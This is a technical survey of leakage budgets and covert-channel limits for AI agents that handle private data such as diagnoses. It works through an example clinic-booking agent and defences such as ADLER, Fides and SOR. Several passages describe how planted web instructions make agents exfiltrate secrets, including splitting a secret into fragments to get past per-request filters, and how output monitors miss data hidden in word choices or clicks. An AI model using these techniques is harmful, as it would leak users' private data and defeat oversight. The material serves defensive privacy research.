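ADLER raised the lenient score of a local model with 1.5 billion parameters from 67% to 85%, and used an average of 52 nats of the budget.

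Budgets of 16 nats or less left accuracy near that of the cloud model without the numbers, far below that of the local model alone. Yuan and colleagues report that 64 nats recovers about two thirds of the gain over the cloud model's score of 1%, because strict accuracy was 49% with that budget and 75% without a limit in the same run. But a user could run the local model alone, which discloses nothing and scores 41% under lenient scoring. Measured from that score, 64 nats recovers only about 30% of the gain.

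A simpler design solved 69% of the problems without sending the cloud anything derived from the hidden numbers. The cloud model wrote a program with placeholders for those numbers, and the user's device ran it offline on the real ones. ADLER used an average of 72 nats per answer to gain another 14 percentage points under lenient scoring.

These charges overstate what an answer reveals. Four random two-digit numbers contain only 18 nats, so a problem with four such numbers can't leak 72 nats about them. The charge measures how far the answer departs from what the cloud model would have written, and that model tends to write placeholders where the answer needs numbers. ADLER may therefore count the same number more than once. The guarantee still holds, but the ledger can use up a budget long before the observer has learned that much.

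Answers to questions about private documents were short and used less of the budget. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the median answer used 10 nats, and a budget of 16 nats had little effect on accuracy. But the local model contributed less on these tasks, and on the main tests ADLER did not clearly beat the better of the two models working alone.

In the planted-code test, ADLER without a limit wrote the code in 46 of 48 answers to requests for it, so the cloud received it too. With budgets of 4 and 16 nats, the code never appeared. Only the 4-nat result comes with a guarantee, which is that guesses succeed at most 34% of the time.

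### From tokens to page loads

ADLER's guarantee covers only the content of messages, not their timing, which can depend on the private document because the local model has to process it. For instance, if a longer document slows the model down, the delay before each message could reveal something about the document's length to the cloud.

A ledger for page loads would need a public reference for browsing: the probability that the agent would open each page if it had the task but not the private data. In the clinic example, the reference could be the average behaviour over all users, which is to open the directory in 62% of runs, the headache clinic in 34% and the MS centre in 4%. The first click would then cost:

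| Diagnosis | Charge for the first click |
|---|---|
| Migraine | 0.09 nats |
| Epilepsy | 0.10 nats |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.48 nats |
| MS | 2.17 nats |

These charges average 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits, when weighted by how common each diagnosis is. This average is the mutual information of the click. The patients whose needs differ most from the average would use up their budgets first. With a limit of 0.5 nats, the agent could open the MS centre for a patient with MS in at most 35% of runs, instead of 80%.

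The agent's software would also have to control the choice of action. ADLER can adjust the probability of every token, but many browsing agents use a hosted model that returns only a finished request. The software would need a list of permitted actions, including stopping, and the probability of each with and without the private data. It would then sample the action itself. Any feature the site can see but the ledger doesn't count, such as the delay before a click or the wording of a query, would have to be held constant or counted separately against the budget.

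When its budget runs out, ADLER continues to write from the public reference. The switch may be noticeable, but the bound already covers it because the switch affects only the token probabilities. If a browsing agent shut down when its budget ran out, the site's operator could learn something from when it stopped. The agent would need some ordinary public behaviour to fall back on, or the budget would have to include the possible stopping times.

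### Adding up over steps and sessions

An observer can combine what an agent reveals at different times. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) discusses bounds on the leakage from such combinations, including *adaptive composition*, in which one step can depend on the result of an earlier one.

The basic bound follows from the formula for min-capacity. Suppose the first session leaks at most *a* bits, so its column maxima sum to at most 2^*a*. Suppose the second leaks at most *b* bits whatever the observer saw in the first, so its column maxima sum to at most 2^*b*. For each secret, the probability of a given pair of observations is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The maxima for all pairs therefore sum to at most 2^*a* · 2^*b*, and the two sessions together leak at most *a* + *b* bits.

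Two sessions with a limit of 10 bits each can leak an entire six-digit code, which contains 19.9 bits. For example, an agent can reveal the first three digits on Monday and the last three on Tuesday without exceeding the limit in either session. The chance of guessing the code correctly rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 after Monday's session, and to certainty after Tuesday's. To keep it at 1 in 1,000, both sessions have to share a single 10-bit budget.

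The ledger below does this by counting the possible outcomes of each action, so it works even if the agent encodes the secret on purpose. It assumes that the agent has to take every action and that the observer sees all of them.

| Action | Possible outcomes | Charge | Left of 9.97 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: opens one of 16 clinic profiles | 16 | 4 bits | 5.97 bits |
| Monday: sends one of four prepared queries | 4 | 2 bits | 3.97 bits |
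| Tuesday: sends a request in one of three time slots | 3 | 1.58 bits | 2.38 bits |
| Tuesday: opens one of eight links | 8 | 3 bits | Over budget |

For the last action, the software could reduce the choice to five links, which uses 2.32 bits of the budget. It has to pick the five by a rule that doesn't depend on the secret. The agent then has 16 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 960 possible combinations of actions, just under the 1,000 that the budget allows.

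The second session's limit has to hold given everything the observer saw in the first, and testing each session separately can miss a violation. Suppose an agent with memory flips a coin in its first session to choose between two pages. In the second session, it opens the same page again if the user has MS and the other page if not. Within each session, the agent is equally likely to open either page, whatever the diagnosis, so an evaluator who tests the sessions separately would measure zero leakage, even though anyone who sees both can tell whether the user has MS.

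The budget has to hold on every path a session could take, because observers who adapt can make the worst sessions more common. Suppose an agent's sessions leak at most 1 bit on most websites but up to 19 bits on sites with long lists of links. If one session in ten involves such a site, the average limit is 2.8 bits. But a hostile operator will build a site with long lists, and every session there can leak 19 bits. ADLER stays within the budget on every path by checking the remaining budget before each token and reducing λ if necessary, whatever the cloud has sent.

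A long exchange can also change the secret. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) argues that an ordinary channel matrix is not a valid model of interactive systems such as auctions. It proposes modeling them as channels with memory and feedback, and measuring leakage with *directed information*. Suppose a clinic's site recommends a drug, the user starts taking it, and the agent later holds the prescription as private data. Mutual information counts the correlation between the prescription and the site's page as leakage, even though the information went from the site to the user. Directed information counts only how each observation depends on the secrets that existed up to that point.

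### When repetition adds less

Simple addition can greatly overstate leakage if an agent repeats the same behaviour. Suppose an observer records 1,000 events, each with four possible values. Counting every possible sequence gives a limit of 2,000 bits. But suppose that, for any given secret, the events are independent and always have the same probabilities. The order then carries no information, and the observer learns only from how often each value occurred. The number of ways to divide 1,000 events among four values is:

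(1,003 × 1,002 × 1,001) / 6 = 167,668,501

The 1,000 events therefore leak at most log₂(167,668,501) ≈ 27.3 bits. With 10,000 events the limit rises to only 37.3 bits, because this kind of leakage grows with the logarithm of the number of events.

*Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) established min-entropy bounds for repeated observations of this kind. The attacker times a device that uses a secret key. The device randomises each input before processing it, which is called *blinding*, so the attacker can't choose inputs that make the timing more revealing.

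An agent meets the same condition only if it starts every session from the same state, does the same task on unchanged pages, and makes fresh random choices each time. A daily check of one news page might qualify. An agent that remembers earlier sessions doesn't qualify, and an agent that deliberately encodes the secret can use the order of its actions, so the limit returns to 2,000 bits.

The logarithmic bound also does little for short secrets. Suppose the clinic agent made its first click again and again, each time with the probabilities in the channel matrix. The provider's chance of guessing the diagnosis would rise as follows:

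| Clicks observed | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 95% |

After 20 clicks the logarithmic bound is 7.9 bits, but the four diagnoses contain at most 2, so the bound rules out nothing.

Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini prove in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks* that an observer of such a sequence can eventually tell apart all secrets except those that produce exactly the same probabilities. The observer's error shrinks exponentially towards its final value. In the clinic matrix, all four rows differ, so the chance of a correct guess approaches 100%. If the agent treated epilepsy and Parkinson's disease identically, the provider could never tell them apart, so it would guess epilepsy, the more common of the two, for both. Its success rate would then level off at 85%.

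*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves that if a system that reacts to its users is deterministic and has a finite number of states, its leakage grows either logarithmically or linearly with the length of the interaction. An efficient algorithm can determine which. Leakage grows logarithmically if an agent can only decide when to stop, and linearly if it can choose freely between two links at every step. A language model has far too many states for this analysis, but a developer might be able to apply it to a small program that restricts the model's actions. The paper leaves systems that act at random as an open problem.

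### Secrets that last and observers who share

A budget should last as long as the secret does. If a bank replaces a six-digit code every month, the ledger can start again with each new code, provided that nothing about the old code helps someone guess the new one. A date of birth or a diagnosis of MS can't be replaced, so it needs a lifetime budget. A lifetime budget of 10 bits, spread evenly over 1,000 sessions, allows 0.01 bits per session.

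Slowing a leak only delays the loss of a lifelong secret. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, found that blinding slows the leak of a device's key, but the attacker still eventually learns all of it. An agent that adds a little noise to its choices has the same problem if it keeps making them for years.

ADLER's budgets also add up across answers. With 4 nats per answer, the guaranteed limit on the chance of guessing a six-digit code is 34% after one answer, 63% after two and 89% after three, and after four the guarantee no longer sets a limit. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend a running ledger for each document. But the same diagnosis may appear in a medical record, an email to an employer and a calendar entry, and three separate ledgers would allow three times the intended leakage. Keeping a ledger for each secret avoids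 this, although the software then has to identify which documents contain evidence about that secret.

Websites can pool their observations as well. Boreale and colleagues model this as a coalition of eavesdroppers who each see part of a system. If ten sites can each learn up to 2 bits about a six-digit code, each has at most a four in a million chance of guessing it. Together they could learn up to 20 bits, enough to identify the code. If the coin-flipping agent split its two clicks between two sites, neither would learn anything alone, but together they would learn the diagnosis.

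A developer usually can't know which sites share data, since an analytics company may have scripts on several of them. The cautious solution is to keep one ledger for each secret and record in it the leakage from every action that any outsider can see. Separate ledgers for each site let the agent do more, but they are safe only if the sites don't share their logs.

### Secrets split across many requests

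Many security filters examine one request at a time. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested how splitting a secret affects such checks. They planted instructions in web pages that told an agent to send a secret from its context to an attacker's server. The agent ran on a single model with 7 billion parameters. In half of the 480 runs, the instructions told the agent to send the secret in one request. In the other half, they told it to divide the secret into four fragments.

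By their measure, the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of the single-request runs, but in only 26.3% of the runs with fragments. Some of this drop came from attacks that failed because the model had more trouble following the longer instructions. But the agent still contacted the attacker's server in about 77% of the runs with fragments, so checking only the first request would have missed many of them.

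Splitting a secret can also keep each fragment below a filter's thresholds. One filter that Lan and colleagues tested on unsplit secrets blocks random-looking values in web addresses only if they are longer than ten characters, so a four-character fragment would always pass. Lan and colleagues recommend analysing requests together and limiting how many an agent can make in a session.

These attacks sent the secret explicitly, but an agent can split a secret across indirect channels in the same way. Under a limit of 1 bit per page load, an agent that chooses between two links each time can reveal a six-digit code in 20 loads, each of which looks like an ordinary visit. A limit per request controls the total only if the software also limits the number of requests and the ledger carries the total over to each new session.

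## Enforcing a budget and what it costs

A leakage budget holds only if something outside the model limits what observers can see. The model can't reliably enforce the budget itself, because the context it uses to decide what to reveal may include an attacker's text. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested defences that depend on the model's judgement. In one of their attacks, the attacker gives an agent a list of real and invented private records and asks it to tidy the list. The agent refuses to delete the real records, so the attacker learns which ones are real. Each decision to keep or delete a record can leak up to 1 bit, even though the agent writes nothing private.

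Three such attacks extracted 44% to 76% of the private items from agents with detailed privacy instructions. Shim and colleagues then moved enforcement into a program that intercepts every attempt to write or share data. This cut the leak rate to at most 3.3% across their tests. The agents still scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The design doesn't cover side channels such as traffic patterns.

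*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that restricting the form of an agent's messages can certify low leakage, which monitoring the messages cannot do in general. In the paper's test, the restriction limited leakage about a private yes-or-no fact to 0.028 bits.

An enforcement program can change the channel matrix in two ways. It can remove columns, so that fewer observations are possible, as OpenAI's rule about publicly recorded addresses does. It can also make the rows more alike, so that each observation reveals less about the secret, as ADLER does by adjusting token probabilities. Both methods lower the sum of the column maxima and restrict what the agent can do for the user.

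### Fetching first and choosing in private

Liang and colleagues propose *Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval* (SOR) as a defence against SNOOP, their attack that infers a user's question from the links an agent opens. SOR is a layer between the agent and the web.

1. When the agent opens a page, SOR downloads the pages it links to, within a fixed budget and without regard to the user's question or the agent's memory.
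2. The agent chooses among the local copies, so its choice produces no request.
3. If the agent needs a page that isn't in the local store, SOR fetches it together with other pages that it picks independently of the task, in random order.

The first two stages make the rows of the matrix identical. Every diagnosis leads to the same downloads, so the agent's choice among those links leaks 0 bits.

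The third stage only makes the rows more alike. Suppose the agent needs one of *n* pages, depending on the secret, and SOR adds *d* others at random. Each batch that contains the needed page then has a probability of 1 divided by the number of ways to choose the *d* others. Adding up the column maxima over all possible batches gives *n*/(*d* + 1), so:

min-capacity = log₂ [*n*/(*d* + 1)]

With 1,000 pages and three extra ones per batch, SOR lowers the limit from 9.97 to 7.97 bits but requires four times as many fetches.

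Liang and colleagues measured how SOR affected the attack and how much extra work it caused.

| Average per question or turn | StackExchange, no defence | StackExchange, SOR | iKAT, no defence | iKAT, SOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's precision | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Attacker's recall | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Attacker's F1 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Pages fetched | 6.5 | 27.9 | 5.9 | 26.4 |
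| Tokens used by the model | 23,800 | 31,300 | 27,800 | 31,800 |
| Model running time | 224 s | 285 s | 173 s | 223 s |

The attack scores measure how well the attacker infers concepts in the question (StackExchange) or facts in the user's profile (iKAT). *Precision* is the share of the attacker's conclusions that are right, and *recall* is the share of the true concepts or facts that the attacker finds. F1 combines the two.

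Recall stays high because SOR still requests the pages that the agent needs. If it fetches pages on four diseases and the attacker lists all four, recall is perfect because the list includes the right one, but precision is only a quarter. On iKAT, recall rose, probably because some of the extra pages matched facts that the agent's own choices would not have revealed.

An attacker can therefore learn a lot even with an F1 score of 0.39. Suppose a question has five main concepts from a catalogue of 10,000, with every combination equally likely, so the attacker starts with 59.5 bits of uncertainty. If the attacker produces a list of 20 concepts that includes all five, precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.40. Only 15,504 combinations remain, or 13.9 bits, so the attacker has learned about 46 bits. F1 also measures the success of only one attack. A better attacker might discard the random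 pages by looking for subjects that keep recurring.

Hiding the agent's path completely would require far more than four times as many requests. An agent that follows one of four links at each of four levels makes four requests, but SOR would have to download all 340 pages below the starting page to make every possible path look the same. A hostile site can make this impractical by adding links, so SOR needs a limit on downloads and a way of applying it that doesn't depend on the secret.

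### Reading from a cache

An agent that reads only cached pages, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode, leaks 0 bits to site operators, because they always observe the same thing and their matrix therefore has a single column.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes the features users lose when they turn the setting on. Search results may be out of date or missing. The setting also turns off agent mode, file downloads and deep research, in which ChatGPT compiles long reports from the web. OpenAI says that it disabled some features entirely because it could not give strong guarantees for them, and that most users don't need the setting. In the clinic example, an agent with only cached pages could compare neurologists, but it could not check who has a free appointment this month or book one.

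The figure of 0 bits also covers only leaks to outsiders through page loads, since OpenAI still sees what ChatGPT reads. On company accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and it doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Malicious instructions in a cached page can still distort an answer. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't escape, and lists apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new attack techniques as remaining risks.

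Whoever runs a cache also has to fill it without regard to the secret. If the cache downloaded a page when an agent first asked for it, the request would reach the site, so the agent has to do without any page that isn't already cached.

A system can get a similar effect by controlling the order of work. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software for running agents in which a step that can read private source files, and every later step in the same plan, has no network access. Under such a rule, a clinic agent would have to finish downloading before it opened the medical record, so the diagnosis could not affect what it downloaded.

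### Labels, policies and short answers

Many tasks require live requests after the agent has read private data. Information-flow control is a way to decide which of these requests to allow. In Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, every piece of data has a label that records who may read it and whether its source is trustworthy. Text that draws on several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, if Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows an email only if every recipient may read all the data in it.

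Once a model has read secret data, everything it writes is also labeled secret, which can quickly block most useful actions. Fides can avoid this by storing the data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. To get information about the contents, the model can query a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. The policy can then allow actions based on such an answer, even if it would block the same actions based on free text.

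These labels record the format of an answer but don't keep a running total of bits. When Fides combines two yes-or-no answers, the result still has the yes-or-no label, even though the two answers together can carry 2 bits. A budget therefore also needs a count of the answers. Costa and colleagues left fixed-format answers out of their main tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

Fides guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, secret data can't affect what those calls write to places outsiders can read. The guarantee doesn't cover which sequence the agent chooses, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the tool calls may learn something from the agent's decisions. Their model also leaves out timing and packet lengths.

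Suppose an agent has one tool for each clinic, which opens that clinic's home page and takes no input. The request for the MS centre's page is identical for every patient and contains nothing private, so the email-style policy has no secret text to block. The agent's choice of tool still reveals the diagnosis. The policy removes the columns for requests that contain private text, but the rows can differ as much as before in the remaining columns. This helps explain why Fides had so little effect on SNOOP.

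A stricter system would have to satisfy noninterference. Costa and colleagues rejected this because it would essentially ban every publicly visible action after the agent has had access to secret data.

Fides was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, to measure how much it reduces task completion. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without an attack.

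| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | Fides with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks in the benchmark, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. The checks reduced task completion less with a better model, and Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. But these figures mainly measure the effect of keeping untrusted instructions away from the model. In the tests, Fides hid data in variables only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential, so the results don't show how much limiting leaks about a secret would reduce task completion.

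Other systems track the agent's decisions more closely. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) makes the model write a complete plan before any tool runs, and labels the plan's branches as well as its data. If a plan opens a certain page only for patients with MS, the request for that page inherits the label of the diagnosis, and the checker can reject the plan. These checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, again mainly because of rules about untrusted data. A fixed plan also does little to protect a secret in the user's request, because the model reads the request before it plans.

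*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a detector for the same kind of influence. The detector replaces one source of data with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same call. This takes an extra model call for each outgoing action. The detector outputs the judging model's confidence score, which nobody has calibrated as a probability, so a ledger can't convert it into bits. *ChainCaps* (2026) is more limited. It can stop an agent from sending out a summary that mixes salary data with public news, but it makes no claim about covert channels.

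### A ledger for each destination

Metere describes a monitor that checks an agent's outgoing messages and keeps a separate budget of bits for each destination. Each budget refills at a set rate, and a message that could hide data uses up some of it. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages to that destination. The paper comes from a company, Enclawed, and its evidence consists of tests of the company's own implementation.

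The monitor estimates how much information content could carry, so it can count content it can't decode against the budget. Base64, for example, is a common way to write files as text using 64 different characters, so each character can carry at most 6 bits. The monitor counts a 100-character base64 string as up to 600 bits, whether it contains a stolen document or a harmless icon. Metere accepts this overcounting as the safe kind of error, but legitimate attachments can use up the budget as a result.

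This method works only if the content looks suspicious. An ordinary sentence can hide data in its choice of words, and a request for a clinic's page can reveal a diagnosis without any unusual text. A scanner that looks for random-looking strings would count few or no bits against the budget in either case. Metere deals with data hidden in wording by rewriting the message. One component replaces each synonym with a standard word and puts sentences into a standard form, which removes columns from the matrix. Another has a language model rephrase the whole message. This adds delay and expense, and instructions in the message could mislead the model.

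By default, most of these components only keep records, so that they don't damage legitimate messages. In this mode, data hidden in base64 or in synonyms got through in full, although the monitor flagged every case. The default mode removed an average of 60.2% of the capacity of the hidden channels in text and timing, and full enforcement removed 100%. The 100% figure covers only the encoding methods that Metere tried, with 20 trials each, so other methods might still leak data.

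A bucket that refills also limits only the rate of leakage. To limit the total leaked about a lasting secret, the monitor would need a single budget that never refills and covers all destinations that might share data. It would also have to count every visible choice against that budget, however innocent the choice looks.

### A worked design for one task

A developer can combine these mechanisms for a single task. Suppose a user has one of 1,000 equally likely neurological diagnoses and wants an appointment this month. The user accepts a 1% chance that an outsider guesses the diagnosis. The budget is then log₂(0.01/0.001), or 3.32 bits, which allows ten distinguishable outcomes for the whole task. The outsiders include the internet provider and all the websites, and they may share what they see. They don't include the company that hosts the model, which reads the medical record and which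 the user has to trust.

The software around the model enforces four rules.

1. *A cache.* Every night, it downloads the same 200 pages about neurology and local clinics, whatever the user's diagnosis. The agent reads only these copies.
2. *A limit on choices.* It lists the eight nearest neurology clinics and fetches all eight live appointment pages in alphabetical order. The agent may book at one of these clinics or not at all.
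3. *A fixed clock.* For ten minutes, it exchanges 20 kilobytes in each direction with the model's host every second, adding filler when there is nothing to send. It then sends the booking, if the agent has chosen a clinic by that time.
4. *A fixed form.* It fills in the booking form itself, leaves the comment field empty and takes the earliest free appointment. If the booking fails, it doesn't try another clinic.

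| What outsiders can see | Possible outcomes | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly download | 1 | 0 bits |
| Visits to the eight appointment pages | 1 | 0 bits |
| Traffic to the model's host | 1 | 0 bits |
| Booking at one of eight clinics, or no booking | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Time of the booking, chosen appointment and form text | 1 | 0 bits |
| Whole task | 9 | 3.17 bits |

The chance of a correct guess rises from 0.1% to at most 0.9%. This limit holds even if the agent encodes the diagnosis on purpose or a hostile page takes control of it, because neither can create a tenth outcome. The limit depends on the software having no errors. A developer can check this by recalculating all the outgoing traffic from the public inputs and the final choice, and comparing the result with the log. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar check on ADLER and reproduced all 57,372 transcripts they tested.

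This limit has drawbacks for the user. The task always takes ten minutes and uses 24 megabytes of traffic with the model's host. The software loads eight appointment pages where one might have been enough, and the earliest appointment may be inconvenient. The most serious drawback is that the list ignores the diagnosis, so it may leave out the specialist centre that the patient needs.

Relaxing a rule multiplies the number of possible outcomes, so the bits from each relaxed rule add together. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026), a paper about choosing examples to show a language model, adds bits in the same way to get a total from a system's log. The table shows the effect of relaxing one rule at a time.

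| Change to the design | Possible outcomes | Limit | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.17 bits | 0.9% |
| The agent opens one appointment page instead of all eight, and may book only there | 16 | 4 bits | 1.6% |
| The agent chooses among 20 appointment times at each clinic | 161 | 7.33 bits | 16.1% |
| The agent can send the booking at any second of the ten minutes | 4,801 | 12.2 bits | 100% |
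| The agent reads 40 of the 200 pages live, in any order and with repeats | 9 × 200⁴⁰ | 309 bits | 100% |

All four changes break the budget, and the last two leave no protection at all against an agent that encodes the diagnosis.

Like any min-capacity budget, even the strict version limits only the average chance of a correct guess across outcomes. To keep that chance below 1% after every possible outcome, the software could ignore the agent's choice half the time and pick one of the nine outcomes at random.

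Only 0.15 bits of the budget remain after one appointment, so the software would have to book every later appointment by a rule that ignores the diagnosis, such as always booking the same clinic again.

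## Judging a leakage budget as a safety specification

A safety specification is a requirement that developers build to and evaluators test against. A leakage budget is a good one only if its author can state it exactly, an evaluator can show when an agent has exceeded it, software can enforce it, and staying within it prevents harm.

A leakage budget is more exact than a rule such as "the agent must not reveal private information unnecessarily", which lets two evaluators disagree about what is private, what counts as revealing it and what was necessary. If a budget requires that outsiders see at most ten different outcomes of a task, whatever the user's diagnosis, evaluators can disagree only about what outsiders are able to see. A limit on the number of outcomes can be set without a prior or a list of diagnoses. A limit on the leakage from any single observation needs both, so it is hard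 to state for a secret such as the contents of a mailbox.

### Why one run cannot show a violation

Some security rules apply to one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a rule a *trace property*, a trace being the record of one run. Their example is a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single log showing a read followed by a write proves a violation, whatever the system does in other runs.

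A leakage budget is a requirement on the whole set of an agent's possible runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a *hyperproperty*, rather than a trace property, which can be checked on each run separately. If a log shows that an agent with an MS patient's record opened an MS centre's website, the leak could be large, or it could be zero because the agent opens that site for everyone. The size of the leak depends on what the agent would have done with other records. Other hyperproperties include noninterference and a limit on a system's average response time across all its runs.

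An evaluator can still refute some hyperproperties with a few runs. If a system violates a *k-safety* hyperproperty, at most *k* of its runs are enough to prove the violation, and no further runs can undo the proof. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) determined which leakage limits are *k*-safety properties for deterministic programs with equally likely secrets. In that setting, min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible observations, so a 2-bit limit allows four observations. Five runs that differ only in the secret and produce distinguishable observations therefore refute it. Refuting a limit of *q* bits takes ⌊2^*q*⌋ + 1 such runs.

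Any limit below 1 bit amounts to noninterference for a deterministic agent, because such an agent leaks nothing if it always looks the same to an observer and at least 1 bit otherwise. A budget of 0.26 bits allows some leakage only if the agent acts partly at random.

The number of runs depends on the measure:

| Limit on a deterministic agent | Runs that can prove a violation |
|---|---|
| Min-entropy leakage of at most 2 bits | 5 |
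| Min-capacity or Shannon capacity of at most 2 bits | 5 |
| A drop of at most 2 in the average number of guesses needed to find the secret | At most 10 |
| Mutual information of at most 2 bits | No fixed number, unless the secret has a limited number of values |

Mutual information, by contrast, is an average over all secrets, including those the evaluator has not tried. Suppose an evaluator tests five diagnoses and each leads to a different website. If these are the only diagnoses, the agent leaks log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If there are 995 others that all lead to the fifth website, the mutual information is only 0.046 bits, even though the five test runs look the same. With 1,000 equally likely diagnoses, the evaluator would need at least 179 runs, each with a different observation, to prove that the mutual information exceeds 2 bits.

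For Shannon capacity, by contrast, Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of runs can refute the claim that a system's capacity is *k* bits. The two results are compatible because Clarkson and Schneider consider systems that act at random and a capacity of exactly *k* bits, while Yasuoka and Terauchi consider deterministic systems and a capacity of at most *q*.

### Agents that sample their actions

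Most agents choose their words and actions partly at random, so five different observations don't prove that an agent is leaking information. An agent that ignores the diagnosis and opens one of five sites at random will soon have opened all five, yet it leaks 0 bits. When an agent acts partly at random, an evaluator can only collect statistical evidence of leakage.

The clinic matrix from the section on measures shows how many runs an evaluator may need to detect a breach of the limit. Its min-capacity is 1.20 bits, so the agent breaks a limit of 1 bit. If the four diagnoses are equally likely, an observer who sees this agent's first click can guess the diagnosis correctly at best 57.5% of the time, compared with at most 50% for an agent within the limit. An evaluator would need about 270 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence. Three runs could be enough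 to catch a deterministic agent that broke the same limit.

An evaluator who can read the probabilities needs far fewer runs. In Clarkson and Schneider's model of random systems, the record of a run can include the probability of each step. Suppose the software around an agent samples each click and logs its probability. A run with Parkinson's disease opens the directory with probability 1, a run with migraine opens the headache clinic with probability 0.5, and a run with MS opens the MS centre with probability 0.8. The column maxima then add up to at least 2.3, which exceeds the 2 that a 1-bit limit allows, so these three runs prove a violation. This works only if the click is the sole random step. If the model first samples its reasoning, the logged probability applies only to that reasoning.

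Randomness also makes it risky to leave choices open in a specification. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a programmer could build a version that always outputs the secret, and this version would do nothing that the original could not. Similarly, a rule that an agent "may open any of these eight clinics" lets the agent pick the clinic by diagnosis. A limit on the total number of outcomes doesn't have this weakness, because removing some of an agent's possible behaviours can't increase that number.

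### Turning the budget into something to check

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by checking the software around the model instead of the model itself. They can treat the model's choices as the secret input and count the different outcomes the software can produce from them. The software is deterministic if the web pages it reads are fixed, so Yasuoka and Terauchi's result applies even though the model acts at random.

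Clarkson and Schneider prove that a *k*-safety requirement on one program is equivalent to an ordinary safety requirement on *k* copies of it running side by side. The booking design in the previous section has a budget of ten outcomes, so a verification tool could examine eleven copies of the booking software, give each its own input, and try to prove that at least two always produce identical traffic. Yasuoka and Terauchi show that no known method does this quickly for every program, even among programs without loops, but the booking software could be small.

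A leakage ledger is another way to make the budget checkable. The rule that "the charges in this run never exceed the budget" is a trace property, so a single log is enough to detect a violation. If the charges are valid upper limits on leakage, an agent that follows this rule on every run also keeps to the budget. Clarkson and Schneider similarly replace a limit on the average response time over all runs with a limit on the longest response time in each run. In both cases, the simpler rule is stricter than necessary.

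Software can enforce such a rule for a narrow task, as the booking design does. For open-ended research, the same design's limit reached 309 bits once the agent could read 40 pages live, which is more than any tolerable budget would allow.

### Why older limits were rates

The limits of 100 bits per second and 1 bit per second mentioned in the background section come from the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The criteria also called for the ability to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. They allowed some leakage because slowing a channel often slows the computer for everyone.

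*The Rainbow Books*, a series of official guides to these criteria, includes detailed advice on covert channels. Developers had to measure each channel at its fastest, with no noise and no other programs running. In one worked example, a program could signal through a shared directory at 0.57 bits per second, below the 1 bit per second acceptable under the criteria in most settings. The series also advises developers to consider what several channels could carry together, but the criteria did not require this.

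In May 2025, when it announced stronger security for its most capable models, Anthropic adopted a rate limit to protect a very different secret, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The limit restricts how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need either a long time or an unusually fast transfer, which Anthropic could detect and block.

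The following table shows how long a channel would take to carry secrets of different sizes, assuming that the weights take up 1 terabyte.

| Secret | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the user has MS (1 bit) | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| One of 1,000 diagnoses (10 bits) | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Model weights (8 trillion bits) | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

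Even at a million bytes per second, copying the weights would take almost 12 days. That gives a security team time to notice, and a thief who is cut off after a day has only a small part of the model. The company will also probably replace the model within a few years, after which the old weights are worth less.

None of this helps with a medical diagnosis, which leaks before anyone can react and stays sensitive for life. A rate limit that kept even one bit from leaking over 30 years would have to be about a billionth of a bit per second, which is in effect a limit on the total. Researchers on covert channels recognized the problem with short secrets long before there were AI agents. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone does not show how dangerous a channel is, and introduced the "small message criterion" as a further measure.

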